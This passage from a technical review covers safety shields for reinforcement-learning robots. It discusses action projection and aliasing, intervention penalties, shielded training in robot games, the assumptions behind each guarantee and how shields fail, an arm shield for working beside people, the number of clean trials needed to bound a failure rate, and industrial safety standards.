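The drone's filter, like many others, projects each unsafe proposal onto the nearest safe action. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways to train with such a filter. The designer can treat the projection as part of the environment, as Oh and colleagues do, or make it the last layer of the policy network and calculate how each change to the network affects the safe action. Markgraf and colleagues prove that the best achievable value is the same either way.

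Both approaches share a problem called *action aliasing*, in which many unsafe proposals lead to the same safe action. If the cart may not accelerate, the shield replaces proposals of 0.5 and 1 m/s² with a command to hold speed. Their outcomes are identical, so a critic trained on proposals gives them the same score. Even if gentle braking would be better than holding speed, the equal scores don't push a policy that proposes 1 m/s² towards braking. When the projection is part of the policy, changing the proposal from 1 to 0.9 m/s² doesn't change the executed action, so the calculated gradient is zero.

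This is the mathematical version of the critics' second complaint. In practice, the problem is milder when the projection is part of the environment, because a learned value function is never perfectly flat. Markgraf and colleagues tested both placements of the projection with an algorithm whose policy always proposes the same action in a given state. In a simulated drone task, the average return was −49 with the projection in the environment and −66 with it in the policy. In a navigation task, the averages were −34 and −51.

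Penalizing corrections restores the missing information. In the drone task, the best penalty improved the return from −49 to −43 and cut interventions from 194 to 46 per run. With similar remedies, placing the projection inside the policy matched or beat placing it outside on all four test tasks, but training took 3 to 12 times as long. For a class of algorithms with random policies, the two approaches produced identical updates.

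A backup policy that replaces the whole action causes more aliasing than projection does. If a robot facing a wall proposes to move forwards and left, projection can remove the forward part and keep the left part. A backup policy discards both, so every rejected proposal in that state has the same outcome.

Hamilton and colleagues nevertheless found that replacement worked better for training. In the planar docking task, they compared agents trained with a precomputed safe set and a penalty for interventions, then tested without a shield. Those trained with replacement docked in 89% of runs and exceeded the speed limit on about one step per run. Those trained with minimal corrections docked in 80% of runs and exceeded the limit on 153 steps. Hamilton and colleagues attribute the difference to replacement waiting until the last moment to intervene, which leaves the agent more room to explore.

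In *Safety with Agency*, Lidard and colleagues (2025) explain that filters that correct an action gradually generally protect a smaller safe set than those that take over at the last moment. A filter built from the exact reachability value can avoid this loss if that value varies smoothly enough. They tested a learned version with 83 people in a racing simulator, and the drivers felt more comfortable and more in control than with last-moment takeovers. The best kind of intervention may therefore differ between human drivers and learning algorithms.

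### Training for competitive games

In a contest, an opponent can exploit a robot that is too cautious as well as one that takes too many risks. *Turning Safety into Competence*, published in September 2026, extends the theorem to two-player games. It proves that if both players train with perfect shields and reach an equilibrium, neither can do better by switching to another safe policy. The result does not cover opponents who are willing to break the safety rules.

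In the main test, two simulated Go2 robots tried to reach each other's end of a 5.2 by 3 metre field. A robot lost at once if it fell, left the field or caused a collision. The new method trained the task policy with its finished shield on and no penalty for interventions. The comparison methods trained without a shield, and the researchers then tested each one both without a shield and with the same shield added. A second game had one attacker and one defender.

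| Training method | Symmetric game: wins | Symmetric game: safe | Attack and defence: wins | Attack and defence: safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shield in training and use | 76.5% | 90.0% | 77.5% | 87.9% |
| Episode ends at a violation | 56.0% | 84.2% | 68.1% | 69.7% |
| Same, shield added afterwards | 51.3% | 87.6% | 46.0% | 69.1% |
| Penalty for violations | 52.8% | 75.9% | 51.4% | 68.9% |
| Same, shield added afterwards | 53.5% | 89.2% | 41.6% | 76.6% |
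| Lagrangian method | 37.2% | 69.1% | 63.0% | 67.6% |
| Same, shield added afterwards | 44.6% | 91.5% | 49.5% | 75.7% |

Adding the shield usually made the robots safer, but it did little to improve their results in the symmetric game, and all three methods in the table won many fewer games in the other one. Their policies kept proposing actions that the shield then blocked. The robot that trained with the shield had learned tactics that worked with it, such as feints and sudden turns.

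Even the best robot broke a safety rule in about one game in ten, so the shield was far from perfect and the theorem alone does not explain these results. The game also favours shields, because a robot that breaks a safety rule loses immediately. On a real Go2 playing against a person, the new method succeeded in 7 of 10 trials in each role, while the best comparison method succeeded in 5 as attacker and 6 as defender. These differences are too small to confirm the advantage seen in simulation.

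### Where the two sides disagree

Much of the dispute comes from different assumptions about the shield. Oh and colleagues assume that it is perfect and stays on, so their theorem is consistent with a drone failing after someone removes its filter, or a robot taking a detour because its shield is too strict. For a robot that will always have its shield, dependence on it matters mainly if the shield can break down.

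Researchers disagree about whether the learner needs a penalty for interventions. Oh and colleagues recommend training with an ordinary reward, and the robots in the touchdown game did well that way. But without a penalty, one of the algorithms that Markgraf and colleagues tested failed to balance a shielded pendulum, with an average return of −177. With the shield still on and a suitable penalty added, the average return was −25. This result counts against the advice to use an ordinary reward, but it doesn't refute the theorem, which describes only what happens if learning succeeds.

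Penalties can also reduce performance. In Markgraf and colleagues' navigation task, where the best route passes close to obstacles, a penalty lowered the same algorithm's return from −19 to −50. In theory, the best policy would propose only safe actions and never incur the penalty, but the algorithm did not find it. Designers therefore have to test whether a penalty helps on their own task.

The evidence on exploration also conflicts. When trained with Soft Actor-Critic and no penalty, Oh and colleagues' shielded cars learned at least as well as unshielded ones, but Hamilton and colleagues' shielded spacecraft failed to improve at all. The spacecraft result is weak evidence about shields, because the Soft Actor-Critic agents rarely docked under any conditions and the reward had been designed for PPO. Shields often sped up learning for the PPO agents. Pranger and Könighofer found that, in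 a grid world with a moving adversary, a shielded agent quickly learned to reach the goal, while an unshielded one never learned to avoid capture.

*Learning When to Act* (2026) reports a similar benefit for controllers that try to send commands as rarely as possible. Removing the shield and its penalty from training shortened the average interval between commands from 0.31 to 0.17 seconds on a cart with a pole. Because the test removed both together, it doesn't show how much the shield contributed.

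Some of the reported gains in learning speed may come from unequal comparisons. When Hamilton and colleagues tried to replicate earlier studies, they found that some had restricted the starting states only for the safe methods, or tuned only those methods. Almost all the claimed improvements disappeared once they corrected for such differences. In experiments by Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues, a drone reached 80% of its final return ten times faster with the filter and safe starting states than with standard training. Safe starting states alone also sped up learning significantly in their tests, so the filter does not account for the whole gain.

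## What each guarantee assumes and how it fails

A shield's guarantee may cover one action, one 20-second run or all future time, and it always rests on assumptions about the robot and its surroundings. The table compares the main systems on these points. It also includes the shield from *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm and Althoff, 2022), which is designed so that a robot arm working beside people can always stop in time. "Training" here means training the task policy with the shield in place.

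| System | Must be known beforehand | Learned | Promise | Horizon | Covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-game shield | Rule and conservative finite model | Task policy | No violation | Unlimited | Training and use |
| Probabilistic shield | Model with probabilities | Task policy | Each action's risk stays within a set multiple of the lowest available | Ten steps | Training and use |
| Adaptive shield with algebraic proof | Equations of motion, noise model | Unknown constants, such as braking rate | Total risk within a budget, typically one in a million | All actions together | Training and use |
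| Model predictive shielding | Exact simulator, invariant states | Task policy, part of the backup policy | No failure | Unlimited | Training and use |
| Gameplay filter | Accurate simulator, force limit, stable stance | Backup policy, adversary | No fall, if the adversary is the worst possible | Unlimited | Training and use |
| Recovery RL | Recorded accidents | Critic, both policies | None | – | – |
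| Conservative Safety Critics | Failure signal | Critic, task policy | Limited chance of failure, with high probability | One episode | Training |
| Sim-to-Lab-to-Real | Distances in simulation, representative Lab rooms | Critic, both policies | Minimum share of safe runs, averaged over rooms | 20-second run | Use |
| *Agile But Safe*, FAITH | Simulator | Critic or value network, all policies | None for the finished robot | – | – |
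| *One Filter to Deploy Them All* | Car-like model, representative rooms | Value network | At most 1% of predictions understate danger by more than the allowance | One prediction | Use |
| UNISafe | Labelled recordings | World model, critic, backup policy | Few false alarms on familiar data | One recording | Use |
| X-Safe | Shape and position of every object | Nothing in the shield | At most 2% of a region causes collisions, with 99.5% confidence | One region | Use |
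| Arm shield of Thumm and Althoff | Top speed and position of the person, braking ability | Task policy | Arm stops before a person can touch it | Unlimited | Training and use |

A guarantee that covers only a short horizon can be much weaker than its percentages suggest. X-Safe computes a new region for every action, and Beaudin and colleagues add up the chances that each region is bad. Their 99.5% confidence therefore falls to 96% over eight actions. By 200 actions the bound guarantees nothing, and their simulated runs averaged about 1,060 actions. The 2% is also a share of the region's volume, so it equals the chance of a collision only if the policy picks uniformly from the region, which a policy reaching for an object beside an obstacle may not do. Beaudin and colleagues consider the assumption reasonable because the measured collision rates were lower than expected, but they want tests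 on more tasks.

The choice among these rows depends heavily on the robot. If the equations of motion are known, Wang and colleagues recommend numerical reachability analysis for systems with few state variables and learned methods for systems with many. They recommend reinforcement learning if engineers can only run the system and observe the result. Camera-guided and walking robots therefore tend to have the weaker guarantees.

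### Four ways a shield fails

If the critic fails to detect danger, the backup policy never takes over. This happened on Recovery RL's surgical robot, where the backup policy was not in control during any of the violations. One remedy is to treat the critic's or world model's uncertainty as danger, as UNISafe does, but this causes many more interventions.

A correct alarm doesn't prevent a failure if the backup policy cannot recover from the state the robot is in. The humanoid monitor trained by active exploration predicted every fall of the normal walking policy, but the balancing policy could not always prevent the fall. A shield that first simulates the backup policy to a stable state can avoid such situations, but it slows the robot down, as the gameplay filter did on uneven ground.

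A robot arm's stable state can be a standstill, but an arm that stops beside an obstacle may get stuck there. X-Safe's backup controller instead moves the arm towards the middle of the safe region. When Beaudin and colleagues replaced it with one that stops the arm, the share of completed tasks fell from 66% to 44%.

A shield that is accurate in its training environment can also be wrong in the real world. For example, the original *Agile But Safe* shield hardly helped on an oily floor. Lin and colleagues address this with a safety margin that grows with the measured disturbance, but it makes the robot slower and takes effect only after some slipping.

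A wrong description of failure is the hardest error to find, because a test that counts only the listed failures won't reveal it. The jumping robot in *Winning a Won Game* often failed after landing when its filter required only that it arrive safely. Computing a second value largely fixed this, but someone first has to notice the omission.

Thumm, Pelat and Althoff (2023), in *Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use a shield that treats a stopped robot as safe. This assumption can fail in one simulated benchmark, where the robot has to press the correct button, and a button can change from correct to incorrect the moment the robot touches it. A stopped robot can then break a rule, so they left the buttons out of the shield, and the robot continued to press wrong ones.

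A designer can look for omissions by listing different kinds of harm. In their survey of robot manipulation, Kim and colleagues count as harms physical injury and damage, steps done in the wrong order, continuing when autonomous operation is no longer justified, and misunderstood instructions. A collision shield covers only some kinds of physical injury and damage.

A valid proof rules out missed dangers and failed escapes within the known model it covers, but it cannot show that the model matches the world or that the failure set is complete. Beaudin and colleagues tested RAIL, a robot-arm filter with a formal guarantee against collisions, in simulation. The arm was still in collision during 0.8% of time steps, and they do not explain why.

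### Replacing, projecting or masking actions

A shield can enforce a correct safe set in different ways. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski et al., 2022) sorts the methods into replacement, projection and masking. Masking removes unsafe actions before the policy chooses, as Alshiekh and colleagues' preemptive shield does.

Krasowski and colleagues compared such methods on a simulated inverted pendulum and found that only the provably safe ones guaranteed safety. The later journal version added a simulated drone. Replacement, which is comparatively simple to build, performed best across these tests, in agreement with Hamilton and colleagues' docking results. A penalty for triggering the shield also improved training. Two small simulated tasks are a narrow basis for a general ranking, and the benchmark is not independent of the arm shield because Thumm and Althoff worked on both.

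Masking is easy if the robot chooses from a short list of actions, but harder if it can choose any speed and turning rate. *Excluding the Irrelevant* (2024), by Stolz, Krasowski and colleagues, describes earlier continuous masks that give each part of a command its own fixed interval. Suppose a robot may drive fast or turn sharply but not both, so its speed and turning rate, each scaled from 0 to 1, must sum to at most 1. The largest such mask allows each up to 0.5, which excludes half of the safe commands.

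X-Safe uses a more flexible mask from the same paper, which shrinks commands along their own direction:

executed action = proposed action × (distance to the edge of the safe region ÷ largest normal step).

Both distances are measured in the direction of the proposed movement. If a joint can normally turn 3 degrees per step and the safe region ends after 2, the mask shortens every movement in that direction by a third. A proposal of 3 degrees becomes 2, and one of 1.5 degrees becomes 1 even though it was already safe. The arm therefore slows down as it approaches an obstacle. Projection would leave the 1.5-degree movement unchanged but put every unsafe proposal on the boundary, and the policy would then have to move the arm away from it.

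In Beaudin and colleagues' simulated test, an arm had to pick a can out of a cluttered bin.

| Simulated arm | Completed tasks | Time steps in collision | Time steps with an intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 73.3% | 31.3% | – |
| With RAIL | 53.2% | 0.8% | 22.5% |
| With X-Safe | 66.4% | 0.04% | 54.2% |

X-Safe intervened more than twice as often as RAIL, yet the arm completed more tasks with X-Safe. The number of interventions is therefore a poor measure of how much a shield hinders the task, because many small corrections may interfere less than a few large ones.

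### A robot arm that can always stop

Of the systems in the table, the arm shield has the strongest guarantee that researchers have shown on hardware near people. In the 2022 version, the learned policy chooses a new target position five times per second. The shield checks the movement 250 times per second:

1. It plans the next 4 milliseconds of movement, followed by braking along the same path to a full stop.
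2. It calculates all the space that the person's body could occupy during that time, given its present position and a top speed of 2 m/s.
3. If the arm and the person cannot meet before the arm has stopped, the arm makes the planned movement. Otherwise, it follows the last braking path that passed the check.

For example, if the arm needs 0.2 seconds to stop, the shield assumes that a hand can move up to 40 centimetres in any direction in that time. The proof uses the same induction as the proof for Bastani's shield, but it covers every movement the person could make within the speed limit instead of one predicted movement. The proof assumes that sensors locate the person within a known error and, in this version, that the arm follows its planned path exactly. Each check takes about half a millisecond.

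All the 2022 tests were simulations. Without the shield, the arm hit the person in about 20% of episodes. With the shield, the moving arm never hit the person, but in about 10% of episodes the person walked into the stationary arm, which the guarantee does not rule out. Both versions reached about 65% of their randomly placed goals. In a second task, where the person blocked the direct path, only the shielded arm learned to go around them.

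Thumm, Pelat and Althoff later ran learned policies with this kind of shield on a real Schunk arm, but they show the results only in a video. In simulation, they also made the arm brake less often by checking the whole proposed action in advance and substituting a different one if it might trigger a stop. This cut the share of steps with an emergency intervention from 2.5% to about 0.25%.

A robot that shares a table with people loses a lot of working time if it stops before every possible contact. *Human-Robot Gym* (2023), a set of simulated tasks, includes a version of the shield that allows contact but first slows the arm to 5 millimetres per second. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2024) allows faster contact by limiting the arm's kinetic energy. The limit depends on the body part, the shape of the tool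 and whether the arm could trap the person against something.

A sharp-edged tool may touch a free hand with up to 0.375 joules of kinetic energy, but a trapped hand with only 0.02. For an arm with an effective mass of 4.26 kilograms, the value at the contact point in one experiment, the limits are about 42 and 10 centimetres per second. The cited industrial robot standard treats any contact below 25 centimetres per second as safe in its reduced-speed mode. At that speed, the same arm would carry more than six times the energy limit for a trapped hand.

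On the real arm, the energy-based shield let the robot cover 93.7% of the path it would have covered without a shield, compared with 55.9% for the version that stops before contact. In simulations with recorded human movements, a simple rule that stopped the arm whenever anyone came within 1.17 metres of its base let it cover only 7%.

These experiments tested the shield near people but not with a learned policy, because the arm followed a fixed pick-and-place path. Thumm and colleagues also measured the force in 100 collisions with a sensor that stood in for five trapped body parts, and no force exceeded its limit. They entered the position of the body part by hand, so the collisions did not test the person-tracking.

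Allowing contact also requires assuming that the person won't move into the arm in a way that makes the impact harder, and that the injury limits are right. Some of these limits rely on human skin being similar to animal dew claws. The newer check assumes that body parts move at no more than 1.6 m/s, although the 2022 paper took 2 m/s from the same standard. If the arm needs 0.3 seconds to stop, a hand moving at 2 m/s can travel 12 centimetres farther than the newer check allows for.

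### How many clean trials a low failure rate needs

Researchers who cannot prove safety have to measure it. If a robot completes n independent trials without a failure, the 95% upper limit on its failure probability p solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, the condition used in scenario-based verification. The solution is approximately

p = 3/n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −3.0. To show with 95% confidence that a robot fails at most once in 10,000 trials, engineers need about 30,000 trials without a failure. At one minute each, that is 500 hours, or three weeks of continuous testing. A single failure raises the requirement to about 47,000 trials. If engineers retrain the policy or the critic, they have to start the trials again.

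Published hardware tests are far smaller. X-Safe had no collisions in 25 runs with a real arm, on a task where the unprotected policy hit the obstacle every time. This is strong evidence that the shield helps, but the collision rate could still be as high as 11%. The 100 clean force measurements would give an upper limit of 3% if they were independent trials of the same kind.

Simulation makes it practical to run many trials, but the trials have to vary in the ways that affect safety. In each of the 2022 arm experiments, training ran for 6,000 episodes, and the moving arm never hit the person. The formula gives an upper limit of one collision in 2,000 episodes. However, all the episodes replayed one recording of a person who walks to a table and uses a wrench, with small changes to the position and starting time. The limit therefore applies only to that movement, and the case for safety with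 any other movement rests on the proof.

### What industrial standards require

Standards restrict how often an industrial robot's safety functions, such as emergency stops and speed limits, may fail. The 2011 edition of ISO 10218-1, since revised, required these functions by default to meet performance level d and to be designed so that no single fault disables them. ISO 13849-1 defines this level as a probability of dangerous failure between one in ten million and one in a million per hour.

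By the 3/n rule, confirming the upper end of this range through testing alone would take 3 million hours without a dangerous failure. That is about 340 years of continuous operation for one robot, or four months for 1,000 robots. Manufacturers instead calculate the rate from the design and from failure data for components such as relays and sensors, but nobody has comparable data for the parts of a neural network.

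The learned systems are far from meeting such rates. In simulated rooms with realistic layouts, the Sim-to-Lab-to-Real robot collided in 20.6% of runs, each lasting at most 20 seconds, which is at least 37 collisions per hour of driving. The comparison is rough because a light bump against a cabinet is not a dangerous failure. The standard's figure also covers breakdowns of the safety equipment, whereas a critic can misjudge a scene while running exactly as built. A low rate of equipment faults does not prevent such misjudgments.

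The arm shield fits this framework better because the learned policy is not part of the safety function. Engineers would have to certify the sensors that locate the person, the program that checks each movement, and the brakes, but they could retrain the policy without repeating that work. Thumm and colleagues call their energy-based version certifiable. They used a laboratory motion-tracking system to locate the person in their experiments, but a product would need a sensor with a certified failure rate.
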